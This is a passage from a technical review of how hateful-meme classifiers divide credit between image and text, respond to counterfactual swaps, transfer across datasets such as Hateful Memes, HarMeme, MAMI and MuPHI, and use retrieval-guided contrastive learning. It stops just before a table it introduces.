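The skunk meme can be divided into just two pieces, the whole text and the whole image. Suppose the classifier gives a 90 percent probability of an insult with both, 50 percent with the text alone, 20 percent with the image alone and 10 percent with neither. The text adds 40 points if it comes first and 70 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 55. The image adds 10 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its value is 25. The two values sum to 80, the full rise from 10 to 90 percent, and the text's share is 55/80, or 69 percent.

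You can't tell from this share whether the classifier combined the image and the text. If a classifier outputs 100 percent when both are present and 0 percent otherwise, each gets a share of 50 percent. So does each in a late-fusion classifier that adds two separate scores of equal size, although that classifier can't represent the skunk joke properly.

Aggarwal, Mehrabanian and colleagues (2024), in *Text or Image?*, adapted a Shapley method from Parcalabescu and Frank's *MM-SHAP* (2022). They cut each picture into about as many patches as the text has tokens (words and word fragments). For example, a 14-token caption gets 16 patches. Those 30 pieces form more than a billion subsets, so the researchers sampled subsets instead of trying them all. They then divided the total of the text's Shapley values by the total for text and image together.

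Their classifier joins features from RoBERTa, a language model, with features from ResNet, an image model, and passes them to a small network. They trained versions on three sets of memes: Hateful Memes; HarMeme, which covers COVID-19 and US politics; and MAMI, whose memes are labelled as misogynous or not. On average, the text received 83 percent of the credit. When the researchers added machine-written descriptions of the pictures to the text during training, the text's share fell to 52 percent.

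This more even split came with worse predictions. In-domain macro-F1 fell from 0.62 to 0.48 on Hateful Memes when both the training and the test memes had captions, and from 0.83 to 0.78 on MAMI. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that the classifier learned to match the captions to objects in the picture, which makes it use the picture more but doesn't help it much in recognising hate.

They also ran a swap test on 100 hateful memes with well-known figures. They made harmless versions either by replacing the famous person by hand, for instance exchanging Adolf Hitler and Anne Frank, or by changing the text with Polyjuice, a program that generates altered sentences. Averaged over all versions of the classifier and the test memes, with and without added captions, macro-F1 was 0.18 higher on text swaps than on image swaps. The gap depended heavily on the training data. Without captions, the classifier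 trained on Hateful Memes scored 0.75 on text swaps and 0.43 on image swaps, while the one trained on HarMeme scored 0.45 and 0.42.

The two kinds of swap may not be equally hard. Altering a sentence can remove its most hostile words, a change that a language model easily detects. Replacing one face with another changes the meaning only for a classifier that can identify the people, and ResNet was trained to recognise kinds of objects, not individual people. Some of the gap may therefore come from missing knowledge rather than from ignoring the image.

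Hee and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about VisualBERT and ViLBERT, another early-fusion model, both trained on Hateful Memes. They calculated how strongly the output responds to a small change in each input feature, normalised these gradients and added them up separately for the image and the text. For VisualBERT, the totals averaged 7.7 for the image and 3.0 for the text, so the image accounted for 72 percent of the combined total. For ViLBERT, the averages were 4.1 and 3.2, and the image's share was 56 percent. Versions of both models with extra pretraining on captioned images gave similar results.

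### Why the two studies disagree

The datasets probably don't explain the conflict, because both studies used Hateful Memes, and Aggarwal and colleagues found a high text share on all three of their datasets. The choice of dataset can still affect whether the image or the text is more useful. *Hate Speech in Pixels* (2019), an early study on a different dataset, found visual cues much more important than text. Accidental visual differences between its hateful and harmless memes could have produced this result.

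The models differ in how they combine image and text. Aggarwal and colleagues call theirs late fusion, although it joins features before classifying them, while Hee and colleagues studied early fusion. But Lippe and colleagues found signs of text reliance in an early-fusion model too. Their UNITER model, trained on Hateful Memes, handled text counterfactuals well but struggled with image counterfactuals. Making memes from image counterfactuals three times as likely to appear in training barely changed the validation AUC, which went from 79.8 to 79.6 percent. Trying to weaken the connections between words inside the network didn't improve the results either.

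The method is the most likely explanation. Hee and colleagues point out that their models received 100 image regions per meme but only about 14 words, so the image total has far more terms. Dividing each total by these counts gives about 0.08 per region and 0.21 per word for VisualBERT, which makes the average word nearly three times as influential as the average region. Neither the total nor the average is clearly the right measure, since an image can influence the prediction through many weak features. Aggarwal and colleagues avoided the imbalance by matching the number of patches to the number of tokens, but their published formula adds positive and negative values, so two words that push the prediction in opposite directions can cancel out.

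Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, tested attribution methods on classifiers for which the correct attribution is known. They paired pictures of digits with text records that contained an independently chosen number. One classifier had to name the digit in the picture and another the number in the text, so only one input was useful to each. The table gives the share of credit that four methods assigned to the text.

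| Method | Text share when only the image matters | Text share when only the text matters |
|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 16.1% | 22.7% |
| MM-SHAP | 55.0% | 64.6% |
| InterSHAP | 1.8% | 91.9% |
| Counterfactual modality attribution | 4.9% | 88.5% |

Input×Gradient, which is closely related to Hee and colleagues' method, gave most of the credit to the image even when the classifier needed only the text. MM-SHAP, which Aggarwal and colleagues adapted, gave most of it to the text even when the classifier needed only the image. Each method therefore errs toward the conclusion of the corresponding meme study. Hasić and colleagues' own method identified the right input every time, as did InterSHAP, a Shapley method that reports the joint effect of image and text separately.

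The evidence that these older meme classifiers rely on text is still stronger than the evidence that they rely on images. The 83 percent text share is well above the 55 to 65 percent that MM-SHAP gave in the digit experiment, although the models and implementations differ. Images alone also barely predicted the labels in Hateful Memes, and in swap tests, two different models handled changed pictures worse than changed text. A more direct test would be to apply InterSHAP to VisualBERT and the RoBERTa-ResNet classifier on the same memes.

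A combination of a word and an object can also be a shortcut, so even correctly dividing credit between the image and the text would not show whether a model relies on shortcuts. Hee and colleagues also examined attention weights, which control how much information passes between parts of the input, and found links between the word "dishwasher" and the image regions showing a woman. VisualBERT had therefore connected the meme's text with its image. It made the same kind of connection in the harmless joke about a dishwasher and a sandwich maker, and wrongly flagged it.

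### MuPHI and the flip rate

A model may fail on a Hateful Memes pair because it does not know the person or old television programme that the meme refers to. Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, tried to rule out this explanation with MuPHI, a dataset in which the harm can be inferred from the image and text without specialist knowledge. In one example, the words "make quick cash" appear over a printer producing banknotes. A model still needs to know that counterfeiting is a crime to recognise the harm.

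Saha and colleagues started with 1,400 pairs of image descriptions and captions that other researchers had written to test the safety of image generators. The pairs cover hate speech, physical harm, pornography and fraud, and each half is meant to be harmless alone. After removing 111 descriptions that were too abstract to draw, they generated images for the rest and added the captions with separate software, because image generators often misspell words. To make text counterfactuals, they had a vision-language model propose positive phrases for the same images, and human annotators chose among them. Two annotators reviewed every meme. The final dataset has 1,630 memes, 659 harmful and 971 harmless.

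Saha and colleagues score a model on *N* counterfactual pairs in two ways:

flip rate = (pairs on which the two predictions differ) ÷ *N*

correct flip rate = (pairs on which both predictions are right) ÷ *N*

Every pair has one harmful and one harmless member, so a model that gets both right must have changed its prediction. The correct flip rate therefore can't exceed the flip rate, and the difference between the two rates is the share of pairs in which the model gets both members wrong.

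| Prediction for the harmful meme | Prediction for the harmless meme | Pairs | Prediction changes | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmless | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless | Harmful | 1 | Yes | No |
| Harmful | Harmful | 5 | No | No |
| Harmless | Harmless | 1 | No | No |

The flip rate is 4/10 (40 percent), and the correct flip rate is 3/10 (30 percent). The model still labels 12 of the 20 memes correctly, an accuracy of 60 percent, because it gets both memes right in the 3 correctly flipped pairs and one meme right in each of the 6 pairs where its prediction stays the same. In general, accuracy on such pairs equals the correct flip rate plus half the share of pairs without a flip. A model whose prediction never changes within a pair therefore has a correct flip rate of zero and an accuracy of 50 percent.

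Saha and colleagues tested vision-language models on 457 text counterfactuals from MuPHI and 1,050 image counterfactuals from Hateful Memes, using several kinds of prompt and without training them for the task. The flip rate was below 50 percent in almost every setting. The highest correct flip rate was 35 percent on MuPHI and 25 percent on Hateful Memes. Labeling each meme by coin flip would give a flip rate of 50 percent and a correct flip rate of 25 percent.

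These results don't show that the models react more to text than to images. The text swaps all come from one dataset and the image swaps from the other, and the datasets differ in their images, their topics and how much knowledge they require.

The low peaks, including the 35 percent one, probably apply to the open models, which had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, but not to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the study. On a smaller test set from MuPHI, GPT-5.5 correctly labelled 35 of 48 harmful memes and 43 of 48 harmless ones. If these memes formed 48 pairs, it must have labelled both memes correctly in at least 30 of them, a correct flip rate of at least 62.5 percent.

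### Problems with the flip test

A prediction can stay the same even when the change affects the model's score. Suppose a model gives the harmful version a 95 percent probability of harm, and the new text in the harmless version lowers this to 60 percent. With a threshold of 50 percent, the model labels both harmful, so the pair counts as no flip. This probably happened often, because the open models labelled far too many memes harmful. On the smaller MuPHI test set, with the simplest prompt, they caught at least 87.5 percent of the harmful memes but also labelled more than half of the harmless ones harmful. Measuring how often the harmful version gets the higher score would help to distinguish insensitivity to the change from a badly placed threshold.

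A high correct flip rate can also be misleading, especially on text counterfactuals. Saha and colleagues instructed their phrase-writing model to act as a "positive and ethical phrase generator", writing uplifting phrases for ordinary scenes and condemning the act or promoting lawful use if a scene showed something dangerous. The harmful captions came from a different source and had no such requirement. A classifier trained on MuPHI could therefore learn to label encouraging or responsible phrases "harmless" and get both members of many pairs right without using the image.

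This is an inference from how the dataset was made, and Saha and colleagues did not demonstrate it. Three label-trained classifiers scored about 90 in macro-F1 on MuPHI's own test memes and much lower on other datasets, which would happen if they had learned a cue specific to MuPHI. Other differences between the datasets could have the same effect. Training a text-only classifier on MuPHI would be a simple check, since a score near 90 would show that the captions alone are enough. Singh and colleagues' machine-made memes raised a similar problem. Tone matters less for the untrained models. A positive tone would probably have raised their correct flip rates, so it can't explain why those rates were low.

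The flip results after training are hard to reconcile with the test-set score. Saha and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, on labels alone. On MuPHI's test pairs, it had a flip rate of 21.5 percent and a correct flip rate of 21.3 percent, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 61 percent. Yet the same kind of model had a macro-F1 of about 90 on the test set. On a set made up entirely of pairs, 90 percent accuracy would require a correct flip rate of at least 80 percent, so the two results must come from different memes or different conditions. One possible reason is the prompt, since the researchers trained the model to answer with a single token, but much of their evaluation used a prompt that asks for written reasoning.

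If Qwen2.5-VL had learned to rely on tone, it should have changed its prediction on most pairs, so its low flip rate is evidence against that shortcut in this model. InternVL3, another vision-language model with the same kind of training, reached a correct flip rate of 59.3 percent. That result could reflect either better understanding of the memes or sensitivity to tone.

Image counterfactuals keep the text identical, so a classifier can't use its tone to tell the two memes apart, but it can still rely on a similar cue in the images. If the people who choose harmless replacements tend to pick sunny landscapes, a classifier can learn to treat sunny landscapes as harmless. A high correct flip rate is good evidence that a model uses the relation between image and text only if the model does well on both image swaps and text swaps, preferably with replacements that vary in tone and style.

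### Finding unusual predictions with generated counterfactuals

Writing counterfactuals by hand is slow, and the writer has to guess which change will matter. Hasić and colleagues' method, counterfactual modality attribution, generates the changes automatically. It uses two diffusion models, which create images or text by gradually removing noise, to propose edits to a post. It keeps edits that change the classifier's prediction, unless that effect disappears when it adds noise to the edited image and reconstructs it. The method needs the classifier's score for each possible label but not its weights.

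The next step is to mix the original and edited halves. The classifier scores the original post, the original image with the edited text, the edited image with the original text, and the post with both halves edited. Let *v*(*I*, *T*) be the score with both original halves, *v*(*I*) and *v*(*T*) the scores with only the original image or text, and *v*(∅) the score with neither. The contributions are

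image = *v*(*I*) − *v*(∅)

text = *v*(*T*) − *v*(∅)

interaction = *v*(*I*, *T*) − *v*(*I*) − *v*(*T*) + *v*(∅)

The method uses log-odds for these scores, but the probabilities from the skunk example illustrate the calculation. The image contributes 20 − 10 = 10 points, the text 50 − 10 = 40, and the interaction 90 − 20 − 50 + 10 = 30. An ordinary Shapley calculation splits the interaction equally between the image and the text, which produces the earlier values of 25 and 55. Keeping the interaction separate shows how much of the score depends on the image and text together.

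The method then compares the three contributions with those for a reference group of inputs and flags a prediction if its contributions are unusual for that classifier. If a classifier normally relies on the text but decides one case almost entirely by the image, a person can look at the edit that changed the prediction to see which part of the image mattered.

Hasić and colleagues tested this by planting shortcuts in the training data. In one experiment with digits, a small marker in the corner of the picture always indicated a zero, and in another, a line of text beginning with "Site:" revealed the answer. Each shortcut appeared in 2 percent of the inputs. In chest X-rays with written reports, a hospital marker that indicated an abnormal scan appeared in 6 percent of cases. The classifiers followed these cues in 77 to 97 percent of the cases where other evidence pointed to a different answer.

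The AUC for separating predictions that followed a shortcut from ordinary ones was 98.7 percent for the digits and 100 percent for the X-rays. InterSHAP did almost as well, with 98.5 and 100 percent, so the generated edits added little to detection. They were more useful for locating the cue. The overlap between the edited region and the planted marker, measured as their shared area divided by the total area they cover together, was 97 percent for the digits and 84 percent for the X-rays, compared with at most 56 and 15 percent for the other methods.

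The test groups were small, with at most 15 inputs each for the digits and 10 for the X-rays. Hasić and colleagues also kept only cases where they had confirmed that the classifier followed the shortcut. When the method flagged the most unusual tenth relative to the reference group, it caught every image shortcut and 74 percent of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms.

Natural shortcuts in moderation should be harder to find than the planted cues, which were rare enough that a prediction based on one stood out. A classifier trained on Hateful Memes may base a large share of its decisions on hostile-sounding words, in which case a wrong flag caused by "Islamic" would look like any other text-based prediction. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that common shortcuts may look typical. A larger reference group wouldn't help, because the new examples would contain the same shortcut. An unusual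 prediction may also be correct, for instance when a classifier that normally relies on text flags a meme because of a swastika in the picture.

The planted cues were also easy to remove. Deleting a corner marker leaves the digit and its correct label unchanged, so a changed prediction shows that the model relied on the marker. But if someone deletes "dishwasher" from a meme about women, that may remove both the cue and the insult, in which case the prediction should change. Someone still has to label the edited meme, much as annotators did for Hateful Memes. The method takes 45 to 71 seconds per input on one graphics processor, so it is more practical for auditing a sample of decisions than for checking every post.

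## How classifiers perform on posts from another source

Researchers can also look for shortcuts without editing any posts. They train a classifier on one collection, test it on another, and compare the result with its score on unseen posts from the first. A classifier that relies on shortcuts should do worse on the second collection, and scores usually do fall, often to about the level of guessing. But the collections also use different definitions of a harmful post, and this alone can cause a large fall.

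### The collections and what their labels mean

Kiela and colleagues rebuilt the memes in Hateful Memes with stock photographs, while the other main collections use memes as people posted them. The labels in those collections also differ in meaning from those in Hateful Memes, where a hateful meme is one that attacks people for characteristics such as race, religion, gender or disability.

In *Detecting Harmful Memes and Their Targets*, Pramanick, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) introduced HarMeme, a set of 3,544 memes about COVID-19. They searched mainly Google Images for phrases such as "Wuhan Virus Memes" and "Trump Not Wearing Mask Memes", and added memes from public Instagram groups. Three annotators rated each meme as very harmful, partially harmful or harmless. Harm here includes defamation and damage to an organisation, so the category is much wider than hate. One example likens CNN,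 ABC and other broadcasters to China, implying that they censor the news. The researchers class it as harmful to the broadcasters but neither hateful nor offensive. Annotators found the definition hard to apply at first. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), rose from about 0.3 in a trial to about 0.7 in the final round.

In *MOMENTA*, Pramanick, Sharma and colleagues (2021) added 3,552 memes about US politics, using the same annotation procedure. They named the COVID-19 part Harm-C and the political part Harm-P, though many papers still use "HarMeme" for Harm-C alone. Most experiments merge the two harmful grades into one class, which then covers 35 percent of Harm-C and 49 percent of Harm-P.

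MAMI, the misogyny collection, has 10,000 training memes and 1,000 test memes. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, its creators gathered memes from threads about famous women, such as Scarlett Johansson, and from hashtags such as #girl and #feminist. *ExPO-HM* (2025) also lists meme-making sites and anti-women forums as sources. Misogynistic memes are generally more explicit in their words and pictures than other harmful memes, according to *Read as You See* (2025), so a classifier trained on them may have few subtle examples to learn from. According to *Learn Before You Judge* (2026), PrideMM contains 5,063 memes about the LGBTQ+ Pride movement from Facebook, Twitter and Reddit, with separate labels for hate, its target, stance and humour.

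The same meme can therefore have different correct labels in different collections. The correct label can also depend on how much context is included. *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (2026) gives the example of a meme that would be labeled normal in existing datasets but becomes hateful when read with the post it accompanied.

### Results from older classifiers

Aggarwal and colleagues trained three classifiers on each of HarMeme, MAMI and Hateful Memes and tested them on all three. VisualBERT trained on HarMeme scored a macro-F1 (on a scale of 0 to 100) of 80 on HarMeme's own test set, 40 on MAMI and 48 on Hateful Memes. When trained on MAMI, it scored 85 on MAMI and 39 on HarMeme. Across all models and pairs of collections, macro-F1 fell by about 29 points on average.

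On a balanced test set, random guessing would score about 50, and giving every meme the same label would score 33. VisualBERT's score of 40 on MAMI therefore suggests that it put most memes in one class. It may still have ranked misogynous memes somewhat above harmless ones, but with a threshold that was wrong for the new data.

Aggarwal and colleagues also trained BERT on nine collections of hateful text, without any memes, and tested it on only the words in memes. It scored 48 on HarMeme, 53 on MAMI and 52 on Hateful Memes. VisualBERT scored 44, 60 and 51 on the same tests, even with the better of its two outside training sets chosen for each. They conclude that mainly the text transfers between collections. The evidence is weak because most of these scores are close to 50, and two classifiers that are nearly guessing will score about the same regardless of what they have learned. BERT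 also had about 107,000 training posts, more than ten times as many as any of the meme classifiers.

In an earlier test, *Feels Bad Man* (Jennifer, Tahmasbi and colleagues, 2022) trained UNITER on Hateful Memes and tested it on 1,751 memes from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board. It caught only 24 percent of the hateful ones, and its AUC was 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. The board's memes can be classified, since UNITER trained on 4chan memes reached an AUC of 0.99 on other memes from the board, although a score that high may be a sign of easy cues particular to the collection. The researchers also noticed that UNITER tended to flag memes containing words such as "Jew" even in harmless contexts.

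Sharma and Patil ran a cleaner comparison in 2026 by training four classifiers on PrideMM's hate labels and testing them on Hateful Memes. Both collections label hate, and AUC depends on neither the threshold nor the share of hateful memes. The AUCs were still only 0.59 to 0.63, while three of the four classifiers have published AUCs of 0.81 to 0.84 on PrideMM itself. The difficulty of Hateful Memes explains little of the gap, since UNITER and MemeFier both reached about 0.80 on it when they were trained on it. The subject matter might explain more, because a classifier trained only on memes about LGBTQ+ people has had little chance to learn how memes attack religious or racial groups.

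### Transfer in newer systems

Saha and colleagues compared three systems on four collections, including MuPHI, their own set of machine-made memes. ProCap uses a frozen vision-language model to describe the picture for a text classifier. RGCL retrieves labelled memes during training and uses them to group memes with the same label. The third system is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned to output only a label. The table gives macro-F1, with bold for tests on the collection a system was trained on.

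| System | Trained on | MuPHI | Hateful Memes | Harm-C | Harm-P | Average on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProCap | MuPHI | **89.6** | 49.4 | 41.0 | 34.9 | 41.8 |
| ProCap | Hateful Memes | 44.0 | **61.2** | 38.3 | 41.6 | 41.3 |
| ProCap | Harm-C | 41.4 | 47.3 | **80.8** | 49.8 | 46.2 |
| ProCap | Harm-P | 59.1 | 52.3 | 54.5 | **88.1** | 55.3 |
| RGCL | MuPHI | **90.2** | 56.5 | 20.1 | 36.6 | 37.7 |
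| RGCL | Hateful Memes | 51.0 | **58.8** | 18.5 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| RGCL | Harm-C | 20.3 | 46.3 | **76.2** | 61.1 | 42.6 |
| RGCL | Harm-P | 21.4 | 47.3 | 49.5 | **89.5** | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | MuPHI | **91.6** | 58.7 | 66.0 | 54.1 | 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Hateful Memes | 74.8 | **62.1** | 58.6 | 59.1 | 64.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Harm-C | 74.5 | 64.7 | **76.9** | 48.9 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Harm-P | 78.0 | 54.1 | 55.6 | **64.2** | 62.6 |

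ProCap trained on Harm-C scores 80.8 on that dataset but 47.3 on Hateful Memes and 49.8 on Harm-P. RGCL trained on MuPHI has the largest average loss, 52.5 points, but some of RGCL's scores are too low to be explained by a failure to transfer alone. In a two-class test with a macro-F1 of *F* (as a fraction), accuracy can be at most *F* ÷ (1 − *F*). RGCL trained on Hateful Memes had a macro-F1 of 18.5 on Harm-C, so its accuracy was at most 0.185 ÷ 0.815, or 23 percent, and reversing every answer would have made it right at least 77 percent of the time.

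A classifier that had learned nothing relevant would be wrong less often. Perhaps RGCL learned a cue that has the opposite meaning in Harm-C. A mismatch in how the data files code "harmful" and "harmless" could also produce such scores. It would fit with RGCL doing much better between Harm-C and Harm-P than from either to MuPHI. Until someone checks for this mismatch, RGCL's average losses are poor evidence about shortcuts.

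Qwen2.5-VL has the best average on unfamiliar data for every training set. When trained on Hateful Memes, it scores slightly higher on the other datasets (64.2 on average) than on its own test set (62.1), but these tests differ in difficulty. A fairer comparison uses the same test set for models trained on different collections. On MuPHI, the model trained on Hateful Memes scores 74.8 and the one trained on MuPHI scores 91.6, a gap of 16.8 points. The gap is 18.3 points on Harm-C and 5.1 on Harm-P, so the average across the three is 13.4. The small gap on Harm-P may be misleading, because Qwen2.5-VL scores only 64.2 there even when trained on Harm-P, while the other two systems score 88 to 90.

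The good results on MuPHI may also have little to do with what the model learned about hateful memes. Without fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-VL scored 47.6 on MuPHI with a simple prompt and 75.6 when told to describe the image and the text separately first. Training on almost any labelled collection might correct the untuned model's tendency to flag harmless memes. The MuPHI test set has only 96 memes, so a score near 75 has a margin of error of about 9 points.

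In a separate evaluation averaged over three runs, Qwen2.5-VL trained on Hateful Memes did drop, from 60.4 to an average of 55.2 on the other collections, while InternVL3 rose from 60.0 to 65.9.

### Why a drop doesn't prove a shortcut

A classifier can lose many points just because the second collection uses a different definition. Annotators recorded whom each harmful meme in Harm-C and Harm-P targets: an individual, an organisation, a community or society at large. Attacks on communities come closest to hate as Hateful Memes defines it. By Pramanick and colleagues' counts, only 32 of the 124 harmful memes in Harm-C's test set target a community. Imagine a classifier with no shortcuts that flags exactly those 32. It misses 92 memes and raises no false alarms, so its scores are

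F1 (harmful) = 2 × 32 ÷ (2 × 32 + 92) = 0.41

F1 (harmless) = 2 × 230 ÷ (2 × 230 + 92) = 0.83

and its macro-F1 is 62. On Harm-P, where 12 of 173 harmful test memes target a community, the same calculation gives 41. ProCap trained on Hateful Memes scored 41.6 there, as well as this imaginary perfect detector of attacks on communities. The calculation is rough, since a hateful meme can target one person and "community" in these annotations includes political and professional groups. Still, the definitions alone could account for a fall of this size.

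Class balance affects scores less for these collections. A classifier that catches 80 percent of harmful posts and wrongly flags 20 percent of harmless ones has a macro-F1 of 80 if half the posts are harmful, 79 if 35 percent are, as in Harm-C, and 66 if 10 percent are. Balance also affects training. A classifier trained on Harm-C learns that most memes are harmless, so it can flag too few in a collection where half are harmful.

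Harm-C and Harm-P follow the same guidelines, so differences in definitions are largely not a problem when a classifier is trained on one and tested on the other. Yet results for these transfers conflict. Pramanick and colleagues found that VisualBERT trained on Harm-C fell only from 80.1 to 74.6 when tested on Harm-P, and from 86.1 to 72.6 in the other direction. ViLBERT's results were similar. Saha and colleagues found that ProCap lost 31 and 34 points on the same two transfers. The two studies used different systems and trained them differently, but neither tested which difference matters.

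A small drop in performance also doesn't show that a classifier avoids shortcuts, because two collections can share a misleading cue. In the original HarMeme study, Pramanick and colleagues examined a harmless meme that VisualBERT had labelled very harmful. They used LIME, a method that hides parts of an input to see which ones affect the prediction, and found that Donald Trump's face had contributed to the error. Most of the memes showing him in their data were very harmful. The search phrase about Trump not wearing a mask was also used to collect memes for Harm-P, so a classifier that treats his face as a sign of harm might transfer well between the two collections.

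Other cues may mean different things in different collections. This could explain why training on Harm-C and Harm-P together generally lowered scores on each, as *Unpacking Hateful Memes* reports.

### Separating the causes

To separate these causes, researchers could relabel the second collection under the first one's policy. Aggarwal and colleagues only renamed "harmful" and "misogynist" as "hateful", which leaves every disagreement between the definitions in place. Relabelling takes work but is feasible, as *DISARM* (2022) showed by re-annotating Harm-P by hand with the specific people, organisations and communities that each meme targets. The same annotators should also relabel a sample of the first collection, so that a difference between two groups of annotators isn't mistaken for a difference between collections.

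Suppose a classifier scores 80 on its own collection and 50 on another. If relabelling the second collection raises the score of the same predictions to 62, the difference in definitions accounts for 12 of the 30 lost points. Resampling the second collection to match the first one's class balance might then raise the score to 64. Researchers next train the same type of classifier on the second collection's relabelled training posts. If it scores 74 on the same test, the second collection is about 6 points harder, and the remaining 10 points come from training on a different source. The split depends on the order of the steps, because relabelling also changes the class balance.

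Those 10 points still combine the effects of shortcuts and missing knowledge. To separate the two, researchers have to test particular cues. They could check whether a classifier trained on Harm-C flags harmless Harm-P memes more often when they show Trump's face than when they show another politician's. If it does, they could confirm the shortcut by swapping his face for another politician's in memes where the policy gives both versions the same label. If the classifier instead misses harmful memes about vote counting regardless of who appears in them, it more likely lacks knowledge of the subject, and giving it the relevant facts should help.

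## Retrieving similar labelled posts

A classifier that was not trained on memes about vote counting might still label one correctly by comparing it with similar memes that people have already labelled. Researchers use similar labelled posts during training to find the posts that a classifier confuses. They also use them when classifying a new post, where the labels of similar posts help determine the new label, so moderators can add examples without retraining the model. Both uses depend on a measure of similarity, which can rate two posts as similar just because they share a surface cue.

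### Training with neighbours of both labels

In *Improving Hateful Meme Detection through Retrieval-Guided Contrastive Learning*, Mei, Chen and colleagues (2023) started from HateCLIPper, a meme classifier that uses CLIP's encoders. They found that its embeddings (the lists of numbers the network uses to represent memes) barely distinguished some hateful memes from their harmless counterfactuals. They compared embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they point in opposite directions. One hateful meme and a harmless version with a different picture had a similarity of 0.90.

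One proposed remedy is retrieval-guided contrastive learning (RGCL), which keeps the CLIP encoders fixed and trains a small network to turn their combined output into an embedding for each meme. For every training meme, a search finds the most similar meme with the same label and the most similar meme with the opposite label. Training pulls the meme's embedding closer to the first and pushes it away from the second. After each pass through the data, the program recomputes all the embeddings, because the nearest neighbours change as the network does.

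The loss for one meme is

ℓ = −ln[exp(*s*₊) ÷ (exp(*s*₊) + Σ exp(*s*₋))]

where *s*₊ is the meme's similarity to its same-label neighbour. The sum covers its similarity *s*₋ to the opposite-label neighbour and to each opposite-label meme that happens to be in the same training batch. RGCL adds this loss to the usual cross-entropy.

With only one opposite-label meme, the formula reduces to ln(1 + exp(*s*₋ − *s*₊)), so the loss depends only on the difference between the two similarities. Suppose the skunk meme's same-label neighbour is another insult about smell (*s*₊ = 0.6) and its opposite-label neighbour is the rose meme (*s*₋ = 0.9). The loss is ln(1 + exp(0.3)) = 0.85. If training changes *s*₊ to 0.9 and *s*₋ to −0.8, the loss drops to 0.17.

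The word "smell" can't produce that drop, because all three memes contain it. An embedding that reflected only this word would make both similarities 1 and leave the loss at ln 2 = 0.69. To reduce the loss further, the network has to use the picture to separate the skunk meme from the rose meme, because their captions are identical. Opposite-label neighbours therefore discourage shortcuts directly, because this loss, unlike cross-entropy, does not reward a cue that a meme shares with its nearest counterexample.

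The method needs such counterexamples in the training set. If "smell" appeared only in insults, the nearest harmless meme wouldn't contain it, and the model could easily use the word to separate the two. Hateful Memes has many counterexamples because Kiela and colleagues added them, while collections of memes taken as posted may have few. Pulling the same-label neighbour closer can also preserve the model's reliance on a surface cue, because the search picks that neighbour for its similarity and it often shares the cue.

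On Hateful Memes, RGCL raised HateCLIPper's accuracy from 76.0 to 78.8 percent and its AUC from 85.5 to 87.0 percent. Accuracy was 77.1 percent without the opposite-label neighbours and 77.3 percent without the same-label ones, so the two kinds of neighbour contributed about equally to overall accuracy.

A small test on counterfactuals is more informative about shortcuts. Mei and colleagues picked out 24 memes from the validation set that differ from a counterpart only in picture or text. HateCLIPper classified 16 of them correctly (66.7 percent) and RGCL 20 (83.3 percent). In the example with a similarity of 0.90, the value fell to −0.80 and the hateful meme got the right label. The result suggests that RGCL relies less on shortcuts, but the difference between the models is only four memes.

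### The vote and the extension to vision-language models

RGCL's embeddings also allow a classification by vote. The system finds the *K* labelled memes nearest to a new one and calculates

score = σ(Σ *yₖ* × *sₖ*), with σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*x*))

where *sₖ* is the similarity of neighbour *k*, and *yₖ* is +1 if that neighbour is harmful and −1 if it is harmless. A score above 0.5 means "harmful".

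Suppose the new post is the rose meme and *K* is 5. The search returns three insults about smell, labelled harmful, with similarities of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.85, and two harmless memes at 0.80 and 0.78. The sum is 2.63 − 1.58 = 1.05 and the score is 0.74, so the vote wrongly flags the compliment. Moderators then add three harmless memes that pair compliments with flowers, at 0.95, 0.94 and 0.93. Because *K* stays at 5, these replace the three least similar neighbours, and only the harmful memes at 0.90 and 0.88 remain from the original five. The sum becomes 1.78 − 2.82 = −1.04 and the score falls to 0.26, so the post is now correctly labelled harmless without any change to the network's weights.

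The score isn't a reliable probability. With 20 neighbours, each with a similarity of 0.9, a majority of 13 to 7 already gives a score above 0.99.

*Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to vision-language models. The extension, called LMM-RGCL in that paper and RA-HMD in later ones, trains in two stages. In the first, the model learns to output the word "benign" or "hateful", while a small added network learns to turn the model's internal state into an embedding and a label. In the second, only the added network trains, with the contrastive loss and cross-entropy. Because the large model stays fixed, the program can store its outputs once, and the second stage takes about ten minutes of a four-hour run. Combining all the losses in a single stage lowered accuracy on Hateful Memes from 82.1 to 77.8 percent.

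When Qwen2-VL-7B was trained and tested on the same dataset, LMM-RGCL beat plain fine-tuning on all six datasets tried. Accuracy rose from 78.6 to 82.1 percent on Hateful Memes, from 85.9 to 88.1 percent on HarMeme (COVID-19 memes only) and from 72.4 to 79.9 percent on MAMI.

Only part of that improvement comes from neighbours. The first stage, which retrieves nothing, reached 81.4 percent on Hateful Memes on its own, so the contrastive stage added 0.7 of the 3.5 points. On HarMeme, the contrastive stage added 1.9 of the 2.2 points. These scores come from the added classifier, without a vote. Voting among the training memes gave practically the same results, 81.8 percent on Hateful Memes and 88.0 percent on HarMeme, so retrieving posts the model had already trained on did not help when classifying a meme.

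### New labels explain most of the transfer gain

LMM-RGCL training transferred to another dataset much better than plain fine-tuning did. After training on Hateful Memes, LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model, reached 81.9 percent accuracy on HarMeme with LMM-RGCL and 48.5 percent with plain fine-tuning.

But the vote drew its neighbours from HarMeme's own training set of 3,013 labelled memes, and the plain model had none of these labels. The baseline is also weak, since 230 of the 354 test memes are harmless and a program that calls everything harmless would get 65 percent right. The AUC still differs greatly, at 89.5 against 61.9 percent.

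Other tests by Mei and colleagues can separate the effect of the labels from that of the training. The table gives results on HarMeme for versions of Qwen2-VL-7B.

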